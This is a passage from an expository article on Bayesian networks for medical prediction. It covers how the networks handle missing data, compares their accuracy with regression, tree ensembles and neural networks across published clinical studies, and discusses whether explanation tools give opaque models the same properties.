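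Mohan and Pearl devised tests for some of the assumptions in a missingness graph and showed that others can't be tested. The invented hospital can check whether severity accounts for the whole link between testing and death. If it does, tested and untested patients of the same severity should die at the same rate, which is 4.8% for the less ill. A higher death rate among the tested would suggest that doctors are reacting to something the records don't include. But the hospital can't check whether untested patients would have had the same results as tested ones, because it has no results for them.

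### De Cooman and Zaffalon's cautious rule

Often nobody knows why values are missing. de Cooman and Zaffalon (2003), in *Updating with incomplete observations*, argue that a program should not then assume that the reason is harmless. They cite Grünwald and Halpern's earlier finding that the conditions that make ordinary conditioning safe hold infrequently. In diagnosis, modelling the reason can take as much work as modelling the disease, and the result may not carry over to another clinic, since clinics gather information differently.

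The Monty Hall puzzle illustrates the problem. A car is behind one of three doors, and you pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 to reveal a goat and lets you switch to door 3. The standard answer, that switching wins with probability 2/3, assumes that the host chooses at random between doors 2 and 3 when the car is behind door 1. If he always opens door 2 in that case, switching wins with probability 1/2, and if he always opens door 3, it wins for certain. Without knowing his habits, you can say only that the probability is between 1/2 and 1, so switching is never worse than staying.

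De Cooman and Zaffalon apply the same idea to missing inputs. Their conservative updating rule calculates a prediction for every possible combination of the missing values and gives the range from the lowest to the highest. If the range leaves more than one diagnosis possible, the program lists all of them.

They test the rule on the Asia network with a smoker who has an abnormal X-ray. Ordinary conditioning gives a 64.6% chance of lung cancer, so a program using it would diagnose cancer. The cautious rule gives no verdict, because the missing values could change the diagnosis. If the patient also had tuberculosis, which would account for the X-ray, the odds would be nine to one against cancer. If the patient was short of breath but had neither tuberculosis nor bronchitis, the odds would be about 15 to one in favor of cancer. Once the doctor knows that the patient has tuberculosis, the rule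 gives a verdict of no cancer, whatever the remaining values are.

For the hospital's untested patient, applying the rule to the lab result alone gives a range of 5.7% to 20.3%, which excludes the true risk of 5.4%. The rule assumes that once all the inputs are known, the fact that one was missing adds no information about the outcome. This assumption fails in the hospital because a missing test gives information about severity even when the lab result is known. De Cooman and Zaffalon recommend treating "missing" as one of the variable's possible values in such cases, which has much the same effect as adding the "test ordered" variable. The assumption holds if severity and the drug also count as missing inputs, but the range is then 3% to 50%, which is too wide to help a doctor.

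Knowing a little about how doctors choose whom to test narrows the range considerably. Suppose the hospital knows only that they test severely ill patients at least as often as others. An untested patient's chance of severe illness is then at most 20%, so the risk of death is between 4.8% and 10.6%. If the threshold for intensive care is 15%, the patient stays on the ward whatever the exact testing rates are.

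### Learning the tables by expectation maximization

When records have missing values, the program can't fill in the tables just by counting patients. The standard solution is the expectation maximization algorithm, which alternates between estimating the missing values and estimating the tables.

Suppose the hospital tests everyone and records severity for every patient with a high result, but for only half of those with a normal one. Severity is then missing at random, because the gaps depend only on the lab result. The 1,000 records look like this:

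| Lab result | Severely ill | Less ill | Severity not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | 160 | 0 |
| Normal | 10 | 320 | 330 |

Deleting the 330 incomplete records gives misleading tables. It puts the share of severely ill patients at 190/670 = 28.4% instead of 20%, and the share of less ill patients with a high result at 160/480 = 33.3%, also instead of 20%. Expectation maximization uses all the records:

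1. Start with a guess for the missing values or the tables.
2. In the expectation step, use the current tables to calculate how likely each missing value is, and divide each patient accordingly. A patient with a 30% chance of severe illness counts as 0.3 of a severely ill patient and 0.7 of a less ill one.
3. In the maximization step, recalculate the tables from these counts as if they were real.
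4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tables stop changing.

Suppose the program starts with the poor guess that half of the 330 patients with unrecorded severity are severely ill. This adds 165 patients to the 190 known severe cases, for a total of 355. Of these 355, 175 have a normal result, and 660 patients have a normal result overall. In the second round, the program therefore gives each of the 330 patients a 175/660 = 26.5% chance of severe illness.

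| Round | Chance of severe illness, if not recorded | Severely ill among the 330 | Severe illness, all patients | High result, severely ill | High result, less ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 165.0 | 35.5% | 50.7% | 24.8% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 87.5 | 27.8% | 64.9% | 22.1% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 48.8 | 23.9% | 75.4% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 29.4 | 21.9% | 82.1% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 10.3 | 20.0% | 89.9% | 20.0% |
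| True values | 3.0% | 10.0 | 20.0% | 90.0% | 20.0% |

The error halves in each round because half of the patients with a normal result have no recorded severity. If more severities were missing, the algorithm would need more rounds. This example estimates severity from the lab result alone, but a full program would also use the drug and whether the patient died.

The bnlearn tutorial works through a shortcut called hard expectation maximization, which fills in the most likely value instead of dividing each patient among the possible values. In the hospital, it would eventually count all 330 patients as less ill. It would then estimate that 19.0% of patients are severely ill and that 94.7% of those have a high result, instead of 90%. Scutari warns that using only the most probable values can make an analysis overconfident, because the completed records vary less than real ones.

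Expectation maximization can fail when a variable is missing from every record or when data are missing not at random. In the first case, different starting guesses can lead to different tables, and the program might even swap the labels "severely ill" and "less ill". As an example of the second case, suppose doctors always record severity for the severely ill and skip it for half of the others. All 400 patients without an entry are then less ill, but the algorithm counts about 74 of them as severely ill because they resemble patients recorded as severely ill. It therefore estimates that 27.4% of patients are severely ill, when the true share is 20%, and more records of the same kind won't help.

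Scutari describes an alternative, bound and collapse, that starts without any assumption about the missing values. For each table entry, the program calculates the lowest and highest values that the missing data allow. When the hospital tests 95% of severely ill patients, it has results for 190 of 200, and 171 are high. The true share is between 171/200 = 85.5% and 181/200 = 90.5%. For the less ill, it has results for only 320 of 800, of which 64 are high, so the share is between 8% and 68%. The "collapse" step then chooses a single figure within each range, using expert knowledge or the assumption that the data are missing at random. The ranges also show which entries depend most on that choice.

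Learning the arrows from incomplete records is harder, since the program would have to estimate the missing values again for every candidate graph. Structural expectation maximization reduces the work by completing the data with the current graph, choosing the best graph for the completed data, and repeating. In the bnlearn tutorial, this method failed to find the correct six-variable graph from 80 incomplete records.

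### Deleting values in a Danish lung cancer study

In *Lung Cancer Detection Using Bayesian Networks*, Henriksen, Van Daalen and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy networks lose as more values go missing. Their data covered 9,940 patients examined for suspected lung cancer at hospitals in southern Denmark from 2009 to 2018, of whom 2,505 (25%) had the disease. The inputs were age, sex, smoking status and 20 routine blood tests.

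About 3% of the values were already missing. The researchers then deleted none, 10%, 20% or 30% of the values at random. At each level they compared a graph drawn by three clinicians with one learned from the data. They also compared two ways of dividing blood results into categories, standard clinical limits and cutoffs chosen by an algorithm. They tested the resulting 16 networks by ten-fold cross-validation.

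The AUC was between 0.735 and 0.757 for all 16. With no values deleted, the learned graph scored 0.756 with either set of cutoffs. The clinicians' graph scored 0.735 with clinical limits and 0.748 with the algorithm's cutoffs. With 10% deleted, the four scores were 0.751, 0.757, 0.740 and 0.746. The clinicians' graph included links from age, sex and smoking to the blood tests that the learned graphs lacked. The learned graphs linked related blood tests to one another, such as different kinds of white blood cell.

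The comparison model was an ensemble of several machine learning models, developed on the same patients in *Pulmonologists-Level lung cancer detection based on standard blood test results* (Flyckt, Sjodsholm and colleagues, 2024). Its AUC was 0.77. When both were set to correctly rule out cancer in 95% of the patients without it, the ensemble detected 24% of the cancers and the best network detected 20.6%. The networks were well calibrated up to a predicted risk of about 40% and overestimated the risk above that. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 50% to 60%, 40% to 50% had cancer.

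Henriksen and colleagues conclude that the networks are resilient with up to 30% of values missing. The result has several limits:

- The deletions were completely random. Real gaps often follow the doctor's suspicions, as in the hospital example, and the study didn't test such gaps.
- Patients had to have results for at least 17 of the 20 blood tests. This made the comparison with the ensemble fair, but it excluded the patients with the most incomplete records, for whom the method would be most useful.
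- Nobody tested the ensemble with deleted values. It might have held up equally well, and some kinds of ensemble have their own ways of handling gaps.
- The confidence intervals extend almost 0.03 on either side of each AUC. They overlap, but that can't rule out a small loss. Comparing predictions for the same patients before and after the deletions would have been a more sensitive test.

### What the software did with the gaps

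It is also unclear whether the study tested summing over missing values. Henriksen and colleagues write that they learned the tables by expectation maximization and ran all their experiments in WEKA 3.8, a free machine learning package, but WEKA's standard Bayesian network classifier doesn't use expectation maximization.

According to the *WEKA Manual* (Bouckaert, Frank and colleagues, 2018), WEKA's Bayesian network classifier assumes that there are no missing values. If it finds any in the training data, it fills them in and prints a warning. It also fills gaps in the test data, using values from the training data. According to documentation from the software company Pentaho, the filter that fills in missing values uses the average for a numeric variable and the most common value for a categorical one. Every input is then known, so the classifier predicts by multiplying table entries, without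 summing over unknown inputs.

The manual describes two main ways to estimate the tables, direct counts and an average over simpler graphs, and *Bayesian network classifiers in Weka* (Bouckaert, 2004) lists the same two. The paper also states that WEKA has no general-purpose inference and names support for missing values as a possible future improvement. Henriksen and colleagues may have written their own code for expectation maximization, but they report filling gaps with averages and most common values when learning the arrows, which matches WEKA's standard behavior.

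The difference matters when there are few inputs. Suppose the hospital predicts death from the lab result alone and loses 30% of the results at random. If the network sums over the missing results, its AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.66. If the software enters "normal" for every missing result, in both training and testing, the AUC falls to 0.62, because patients with a lost result look the same as those with a normal one. The Danish networks had 23 inputs, and many of the blood tests overlap, so filling in a missing value would lower the AUC much less. For three tests, including potassium, the algorithm's cutoffs put every result into a single category, so deleting those results couldn't affect the predictions.

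If the standard classifier made the predictions, the steady AUC shows that the remaining blood tests made up for the missing ones, but it is no evidence that Bayesian networks handle gaps better than other models. Henriksen and colleagues plan a more informative test, training a network on a small, detailed data set and then applying it to larger ones with real gaps.

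## Accuracy against regression, tree ensembles and neural networks

In the Danish lung cancer study, the best Bayesian network's AUC was within 0.02 of the ensemble's. Other researchers have found much larger gaps or no gap, and sometimes the network did better. The size of the gap depends largely on how researchers build the network, how much data they have and which model they compare it with.

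### A network that did worse than the average

The widest gap comes from the Gamma Knife study by Uchiyama and colleagues, whose network predicts how many months patients with brain tumours will live. They tested it on 350 patients whose data they had not used to fit it. Six neurosurgeons with 6 to 25 years of experience predicted survival for the same patients.

They also trained four standard models: a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. A support vector machine predicts from a patient's similarity to certain training patients.

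The main measure was the root mean square error (RMSE): square each error, average the squares and take the square root. The result is in months, and large errors count heavily. R² compares this error with the spread of the patients' survival times:

R² = 1 − (RMSE / standard deviation of survival)²

A perfect model has an R² of 1. Giving every patient the group's average survival scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

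| Predictor | RMSE (months) | R² | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 14.90 | −0.231 | 350 test patients |
| Six neurosurgeons | 12.95 to 14.36 | −0.143 to 0.070 | the same 350 |
| Support vector machine | 11.59 | 0.153 | repeated cross-validation |
| Neural network | 11.40 | 0.177 | repeated cross-validation |
| Decision tree | 11.00 | 0.234 | repeated cross-validation |
| Random forest | 10.84 | 0.256 | repeated cross-validation |

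By the formula for R², predicting the average survival of the 350 test patients for each of them would have produced an error of about 13.4 months, 1.5 months lower than the network's.

All six physicians had a lower RMSE than the network, and five of the six had a lower mean absolute error. Uchiyama and colleagues write that the network's accuracy falls within the range of the physicians', which is true of the mean absolute error but not of the RMSE.

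The forest's score comes from cross-validation, not from the 350 test patients, so the comparison isn't like for like. The test patients were also harder to predict. The published figures imply that their survival times had a standard deviation of about 13.4 months, compared with 12.6 in the cross-validation. If the forest had reached the same R² on the test patients, its error would have been about 11.6 months and the gap would shrink from 4.1 months to 3.3, which is still large given that median survival was 7 months.

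It is also unclear which network scored 14.90. The paper gives two accounts of where the graph came from, as described earlier, and its methods section divides survival into ten bins with equal numbers of patients, while its results section reports five.

A lack of useful information alone can't explain a negative R², because a network that had learned nothing would predict roughly the average for everyone and score about 0. This network's predictions must have departed from the average in the wrong direction for many patients. That could happen if the tables had very few patients per row, or if the network reported the single most likely bin instead of averaging over all bins. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether either was the cause.

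Uchiyama and colleagues attribute the gap to a well-established trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Their decision tree is evidence against this. It sorts patients into at most four groups, using no more than two yes/no questions for each patient. It is easier to follow than the network, yet its error was only 0.16 months higher than the forest's. They also suggest closing the gap by combining the expert's structure with probabilities estimated from data, but they had already done this.

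They also found that the network and the physicians both badly underestimated the survival of patients who lived unexpectedly long. They conclude that the records lack something important about these patients. That may be right, but they didn't examine the forest's errors in the same way. If the forest identified some of these patients, the records contain at least some of that information.

### Losing information in the bins

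Most Bayesian networks store probabilities in tables, so someone has to cut continuous values such as age or a blood test result into categories. The network then cannot distinguish values within a category. Suppose the hospital's "high" lab results include both moderately high and very high ones. Among the severely ill, 50% have a very high result and 40% a moderately high one. Among everyone else, the figures are 2% and 18%.

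| Lab result | Share of patients | Risk of death with two categories | Risk of death with three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 11.6% | 20.3% | 30.0% |
| Moderately high | 22.4% | 20.3% | 15.2% |
| Normal | 66.0% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The third category raises the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.69, but it can change many decisions. If the threshold for intensive care is 25%, no patients qualify under the network with two categories, while everyone with a very high result qualifies under the network with three.

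A regression or a forest can use a measurement's exact value. A Bayesian network can too, if the builder replaces some of its tables with formulas. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* explains that this requires stronger assumptions, often that values follow a bell curve. It also notes that clinicians are used to reasoning with cutoffs.

### Too few patients per row

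Adding categories creates a different problem, because every extra category of a parent multiplies the number of rows in its child's table. In *Predicting Atrial Fibrillation Relapse Using Bayesian Networks*, Alves, Matos and colleagues (2025) studied 480 patients in Portugal who had a procedure to stop an irregular heart rhythm, which came back in 166 of them. They used medical knowledge to draw seven arrows into relapse, from age, sex, smoking, type of atrial fibrillation, sleep apnea, the volume of the heart's left atrium and the amount of fat around the heart. Three of these factors have three categories and four have two, so the table for relapse has 432 rows, with an average of about one patient per row. A logistic regression on the same categories needs 11 numbers, because it assumes that each factor changes the odds by the same proportion whatever the others are.

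The published examples show how rows with few patients can distort the estimates. The network gives a non-smoking man of 45 or younger, with the lowest-risk value of every other variable, a 7.5% chance of relapse. It gives a woman with the same values 16.8%, although women in the study relapsed less often than men (30% compared with 38%). The 16.8% is close to 1/6, and 11 of the 18 published risks are within half a percentage point of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4, as you would expect from rows with only a handful of patients.

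The network's AUC was nevertheless a respectable 0.752. Alves and colleagues calculated it by training the tables on many random samples of the patients and averaging at least 30 predictions for each patient. Averaging reduces the noise from table rows estimated from few patients, just as a random forest reduces the noise in its trees. The 0.752 is therefore the AUC of a group of networks. A clinic would use a single network, which would probably do worse.

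Alves and colleagues tested no other kind of model on these patients. They mention a 19-variable machine learning tool with an AUC of 0.72, but that figure comes from different patients, so it can't show whether the network is more or less accurate than the tool.

The study does show that the network can partly make up for a missing scan. Left atrial volume and heart fat require a scan, and without them the AUC fell to 0.661. Entering the patient's body mass index raised it to 0.703, because the graph has an arrow from body mass index to heart fat.

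### Missing arrows and false independence

A missing arrow costs accuracy when the independence it claims is false, and more records won't fix that.

Shayakhmetova, Tasbolatuly and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data*, provide an example, apparently without noticing. They used a US health survey to predict whether a person's blood contains antibodies to at least one of 19 allergens. In their graph, only two variables have arrows into this outcome: the total level of the antibody IgE and the percentage of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Age and sex have arrows to one or both of these but none to the outcome. By d-separation, age and sex should add nothing to the prediction once the two blood measurements are known.

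Among the comparison models, a logistic regression on the two blood measurements had an AUC of 0.809, and adding age and sex raised it to 0.824. The claimed independence is therefore false, though the loss in AUC is small.

Shayakhmetova and colleagues also report that the network's AUC rose from 0.808 to 0.820 when they added age and sex. The published network can't produce that increase, because entering age and sex doesn't change any of its predictions when both blood measurements are known. Presumably they scored a version with extra arrows. The published network's AUC would have stayed at 0.808, slightly below the regression's.

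### Fitting every variable instead of the outcome

A regression is fitted only to predict the outcome from the inputs. Algorithms that learn a Bayesian network usually score how well the network fits all the variables, and the outcome may account for only a small part of the score.

In the hospital network, the entropy (uncertainty measured in bits) of a patient's four values is 2.32 bits. Only 0.40 bits of this, or 17%, is uncertainty about whether the patient dies once severity and treatment are known. If the hospital added 20 more lab tests like the first, the share would fall to about 3%. An algorithm choosing its next arrow might then connect two of the tests, which improves the total fit, and leave out a weaker arrow that would improve the prediction of death.

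Ha, Schlender and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Parallel Adaptive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Learning of Discretized Bayesian Network Classifiers* by changing the score. Their program, Baymex, maintains a population of candidate networks, varies and recombines them, and keeps the best. It judges each candidate by the probability it gave to each patient's actual outcome, with a second score that penalizes large tables. It also chooses the bin cutoffs during the search, so they suit the prediction.

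Early versions overfitted badly. The search produced networks with complexity scores of up to about 100 billion that did well on the training patients, but on held-back patients only networks with scores up to about 1,000 were still worth considering. Ha and colleagues therefore added a complexity limit that adjusts to the results on the held-back patients.

One study compared Baymex with four familiar methods on three survival problems. Each result is the median AUC over 30 splits of the training data.

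| Outcome | Patients tested | Baymex | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, seriously ill hospital patients | 888 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Two-year survival, head and neck cancer | 364 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Three-month survival, cancer spread to the spine | 339 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

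These results are encouraging, but Ha and colleagues present them generously. They say that Baymex performed best on the head and neck cancer data, although naive Bayes and the forest both had higher medians and the three were statistically tied. The table shows results for the better of two ways of choosing the final network, and the other scored 0.60 and 0.77 on the two cancer problems. The networks drawn in the paper have AUCs of 0.67, 0.68 and 0.83, but these figures are too high because they picked the networks by their scores on the test patients.

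The search also took 24 hours on 16 processor cores for each split of the two larger data sets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, similarly found that methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train. Part of the drawback of a transparent model can therefore be longer computing time instead of lower accuracy.

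Because Baymex fits a network to one outcome, its search does not select for good answers to other questions, such as what a patient's survival suggests about their earlier condition. If the hospital needs those answers, it may prefer a network that fits all the variables but predicts the outcome slightly less accurately.

### When the gaps disappear

Bayesian networks do as well as other models when the inputs are few and already in categories, every row has plenty of patients and the important arrows are present. The allergy network used two blood measurements with three categories each, which divided 8,285 people into nine rows of 36 to 2,409 people. On these inputs, the network and the forest both had an AUC of 0.808, and the regression had an AUC of 0.809.

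This tie was almost guaranteed. All three models received data that sorted people into the same nine groups, so the best any of them could do was estimate how often people in each group have the antibodies. Shayakhmetova and colleagues also say they would expect this. But total IgE is continuous, and they didn't test how much better a forest would do with the original values. The study therefore shows that the network used its categories well, but not whether using categories reduced accuracy.

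In a study in Pavia, Italy, Nicora, Catalano and colleagues (2024) predicted whether doctors would admit a COVID-19 patient or send them home (*Bayesian Networks in the Management of Hospital Admissions*). The comparison was fairer to the forest, which received the original numbers while the network used categories. They trained both models on 90% of the 660 patients from the first wave in spring 2020, and tested them on the other 66 and on 462 patients from the third wave a year later. By then there were new variants and treatments, and the share of patients admitted had risen from about half to 68%.

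| | First wave, network | First wave, forest | Third wave, network | Third wave, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Admitted patients identified | 78% | 72% | 65% | 71% |
| Patients sent home identified | 73% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

In the first wave, the network classified only three more of the 66 patients correctly, which is weak evidence that it is more accurate. The two differences in AUC are also weak evidence, and a statistical test found no significant difference in the third wave.

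Nicora and colleagues conclude that both models held up well and that the shift in the data may not harm the network's structure. The steady AUC supports them, but the share of admitted patients the network identified fell from 78% in the first wave to 65% in the third, while the forest's share barely changed. Following the network's predictions in the third wave would have sent home about 110 of the 315 admitted patients, compared with about 91 for the forest. The 78% is based on about 36 patients, so the true drop may be smaller.

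The network's first version was a small graph based on expert advice, in which admission depended on age, sex and breathing difficulties. It identified 85% of the admitted patients but only about 20% of those sent home, so Nicora and colleagues used an algorithm to add the other variables based on the data. Five of these came from a neural network that scores chest X-rays for signs such as fluid in the lungs. A doctor can trace how the Bayesian network gets from those scores to its prediction, but not how the neural network gets the scores from an X-ray.

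### A gap that the AUC hides

The review of sepsis prediction lists AUCs between 0.74 and 0.97 for Bayesian networks and other models. Most of these can't be compared, so they don't show which method is better. For example, one network reached 0.94 on 741 emergency patients under a definition of sepsis that doctors have since replaced. A tree ensemble reached 0.74 on 22,853 intensive care stays, predicting sepsis four hours ahead under the current definition.

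*Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* (Valik, Ward and colleagues, 2023) compared SepsisFinder, a Bayesian network, with gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Both models used the same routine data from wards outside intensive care at a single Swedish hospital, and both recalculated sepsis risk up to once an hour. The test covered 26,550 admissions, of which 2,602 involved sepsis.

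The AUCs were almost identical, at 0.950 for the network and 0.949 for the trees. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.189 for the network and 0.239 for the trees.

| At the threshold where both catch 42% of cases | Bayesian network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 4,478 | 3,070 |
| False alarms per true alarm | 4.1 | 2.8 |
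| Average warning before sepsis began | 5.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Median warning | 1 hour | 0 hours |

The AUC barely reflects this difference because sepsis is rare. At this threshold, about 1.3% of the network's screenings and 0.8% of the trees' produced a false alarm. That gap of about half a percentage point adds up because each model screened patients more than 350,000 times. If the hospital lowers the threshold to catch 85% of cases, the difference nearly disappears, with 9.9 false alarms per true alarm for the network and 9.4 for the trees.

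The review reports the matching AUCs and the network's earlier warnings, but leaves out its lower precision. Valik and colleagues report the lower precision too, and argue that earlier warnings are worth some extra false alarms because delays in treating sepsis cause deaths. That is reasonable, but staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore them. A trial would be needed to show which model helps patients more.

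The review concedes that deep neural networks model changes over time better than Bayesian networks do. It also says that some tasks involving images, brain and heart recordings, and text can reach high performance only with data-driven algorithms, and that giving up performance purely for explainability would be unrealistic.

### Is the trade-off real?

Researchers disagree about how often transparency reduces accuracy. The 2025 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* states the conventional view that more accurate models tend to be less explainable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls this a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure, where she argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well once the data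 is carefully prepared. A readable model also helps people find and fix mistakes in the data, which can make the final model more accurate. She therefore wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Much of the evidence here supports her. In the Gamma Knife study, a tree with two levels of questions nearly matched a forest. Logistic regression was within 0.02 of the forest on all three of Ha and colleagues' problems and slightly ahead on one. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug research problems in which opaque ensembles were only slightly more accurate than interpretable models. It also describes a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. That study also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. Similarly,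 the Pavia clinicians preferred a bar chart to a Bayesian network's explanation.

Simple models sometimes predict better than complex ones, particularly on patients from a different source than the training data. *Construction and validation of a 28-day mortality prediction model for refeeding syndrome* is one example. Refeeding syndrome is a dangerous reaction to resuming nutrition. On one outside group of patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.809, compared with 0.762 for boosted trees and 0.583 for a random forest. On a second outside group, all three had AUCs between 0.727 and 0.748.

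Boosted trees are sometimes much more accurate. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* predicts which adults have both obesity and depression. On external US survey data, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.886, compared with 0.778 for logistic regression and 0.759 for naive Bayes. Even someone building a Bayesian network carefully might struggle to close a gap of more than 0.1. But the same boosted trees scored only 0.744 and 0.783 on two groups of Korean patients, and models rarely do so much better on external data. Something about the US data may have made the task unusually easy for them.

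Bayesian networks can also beat other transparent models. In *Construction of a Bayesian network-based risk prediction model for hepatocellular carcinoma*, a network that predicted liver cancer in patients with cirrhosis had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.780 for logistic regression. The average squared errors of their probabilities were nearly the same (0.052 and 0.056), so the network's advantage was mostly in ranking patients by risk.

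Another way to keep an opaque model's accuracy is to make part of it open to inspection. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) starts from a neural network pretrained to handle tabular data. It replaces the last step with a weighted average of the training cases' outcomes, so a user can see how much each case counted. Its accuracy over 55 data sets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original. As with the X-ray scores in Pavia, only the final step is open to inspection, since a neural network still determines which cases count as similar.

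If Rudin is right, an accurate transparent model often exists, but a particular Bayesian network won't necessarily be one. An expert's graph can leave out an arrow that matters, and a table with 432 rows can be far too large for 480 patients. On ordinary clinical data, most of the well-matched comparisons above differ by 0.03 or less in AUC, in either direction. The Gamma Knife network trailed by much more than that, even against a tree that anyone could read, so its low accuracy is better explained by how it was built than by its transparency.

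To find out why a forest is more accurate than the network, a builder can train the forest twice on the same patients, once with the original values and once with the network's categories. If the forest beats the network only with the original values, the categories are the likely cause. If it also wins with the categories, the builder can compare the network's accuracy on the patients used to fit it with its accuracy on new ones. A large drop on new patients suggests that some rows of its probability tables were estimated from too few cases. If the network does equally badly on both, it is probably missing an arrow.

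## Whether opaque predictors can be given the same properties

A hospital that finds boosted trees more accurate than its Bayesian network may want to use the trees without losing inspection, expert knowledge, what-if answers and predictions from incomplete records. Tools exist for all four, but each does only part of what a graph does. Some researchers instead pair a readable model with a neural network or a language model.

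### Explaining a prediction afterwards

SHAP, the method the Pavia clinicians preferred, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who contributed unequally. Here the players are the patient's input values, and the payout is the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average risk.

Suppose the hospital trains boosted trees to predict death from the lab result and the drug, with enough records to match the network's four predictions, which range from 5.3% to 27.3%. For a patient on the drug with a high result, the program divides 27.3 − 10.6 = 16.7 percentage points between the two inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages what each contributes.

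| Order | Lab result adds | Drug adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab result first | 9.6 points | 7.0 points |
| Drug first | 6.3 points | 10.4 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8.0 points | 8.7 points |

The scores depend on how the program handles an input it hasn't added yet. The table averages over patients who share the known value, so adding the drug first gives the 21.0% risk of all patients on the drug. Many programs instead fill in the missing input with values drawn from all patients. The lab result then scores 9.5 points and the drug 7.1, which reverses their ranking.

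Neither version includes severe illness, although it is the only reason that being on the drug raises the predicted risk. Severity isn't an input to the trees, so it can't get a score. The network's explanation of the same prediction does include severity.

LIME, another popular method, makes small random changes to the patient's values, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear formula to the results. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that LIME's explanations vary with the random sample, with how much the copies differ from the original, and from one patient to the next.

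Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that post-hoc explanation methods leave people unable to contest a decision, because anyone who disputes the explanation is disputing an approximation made by a separate procedure. This objection fits LIME better than exact Shapley values, which add up to the model's own prediction. But Shapley values don't describe the steps the model took either, so a patient can't use them to challenge a particular step.

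### Telling a tree ensemble which way an effect runs

The most common way to put expert knowledge into boosted trees is to constrain the direction of an input's effect. If a doctor says the drug never raises the risk of death, the program rejects any split that would predict a higher risk for patients on the drug than for otherwise identical patients off it. Since this constraint holds for every tree, it also holds for their sum.

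This helps when records are scarce. Suppose the hospital has only 100 records, which include severity, and 20 of the patients are severely ill. Of these, five of the 16 on the drug die (31%), and one of the four not on it dies (25%). Unconstrained trees could predict a higher risk of death with the drug. With the constraint, the closest permitted fit gives both groups the pooled risk, 6/20 = 30%.

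The same constraint makes predictions worse if severity isn't an input. Patients on the drug die more often than others with the same lab result, but the constraint prevents the trees from predicting this. The best they can do is ignore the drug and predict a 20.3% risk of death after a high result and 5.7% after a normal one, which lowers the AUC from 0.70 to 0.67. The doctor was right about the drug's effect, but the constraint applies to the association between being on the drug and dying.

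Experts also have no direct way to build into the trees the fact that the lab result adds nothing once severity is known. The builder can drop the lab result, but then the trees can't use it for patients whose severity is unknown. A Bayesian network with no arrow from the lab result to death ignores the result when severity is known and uses it otherwise.

### Changing an input and running the model again

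The simplest way to answer a what-if question with an opaque model is to change one input, keep the others fixed and run the model again. For a patient with a high lab result who isn't on the drug, the trees predict a 14.0% risk. Switching the drug to "yes" raises the prediction to 27.3%.

That is the risk for a patient whom a colleague has already put on the drug. Prescribing the drug would lower the risk instead.

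Rerunning the model for every patient with one input changed and averaging the predictions does not generally give the conditional risk. Setting the lab result to "high" for everyone gives an average risk of 17.2%, although 20.3% of patients with a high result die. The average keeps the share of patients on the drug at 24%, but 47% of patients with a high result are on it. Setting the drug for everyone gives answers that match neither the conditional risks nor the effects of treatment, unless severity is among the inputs.

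| Risk of death | Drug: yes | Drug: no |
|---|---|---|
| Patients found on or off the drug | 21.0% | 7.4% |
| Trees trained on lab result and drug, rerun for everyone | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| Trees trained on severity and drug, rerun for everyone | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| True effect of giving or withholding the drug | 8.4% | 14.0% |

Opaque models can therefore predict the effects of actions if their inputs include the common causes of treatment and outcome and exclude anything the treatment changes. Someone has to choose those inputs, usually with a causal graph.

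### Default branches for missing values

Gradient-boosted trees can use records with missing values as they are. At each split, the program tries sending all the patients who are missing that value down one branch, then the other, and keeps whichever fits the outcomes better. That branch becomes the default for future patients missing the same value.

Suppose again that the hospital's doctors order the lab test for 95% of severely ill patients and 40% of the others, and that the trees predict death from the lab result alone. Untested patients have only a 5.4% risk of death, so grouping them with patients who have a normal result fits much better than grouping them with those who have a high one. A later split can separate the untested patients from those with a normal result, whose risk is 6.8%.

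The trees make the same predictions as the network with its "test ordered" variable, without anyone having to think of adding one. Both depend on the hospital's testing policy. If the policy changes, the network's builder can correct its predictions by changing two table entries, while the trees need retraining.

Default branches also have to be learned from records with missing values, so if the training records are complete, the choice of branch is arbitrary. A Bayesian network trained on complete records can still sum over missing values, provided the reason they are missing can be ignored.

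### Curves that reveal bad imputation

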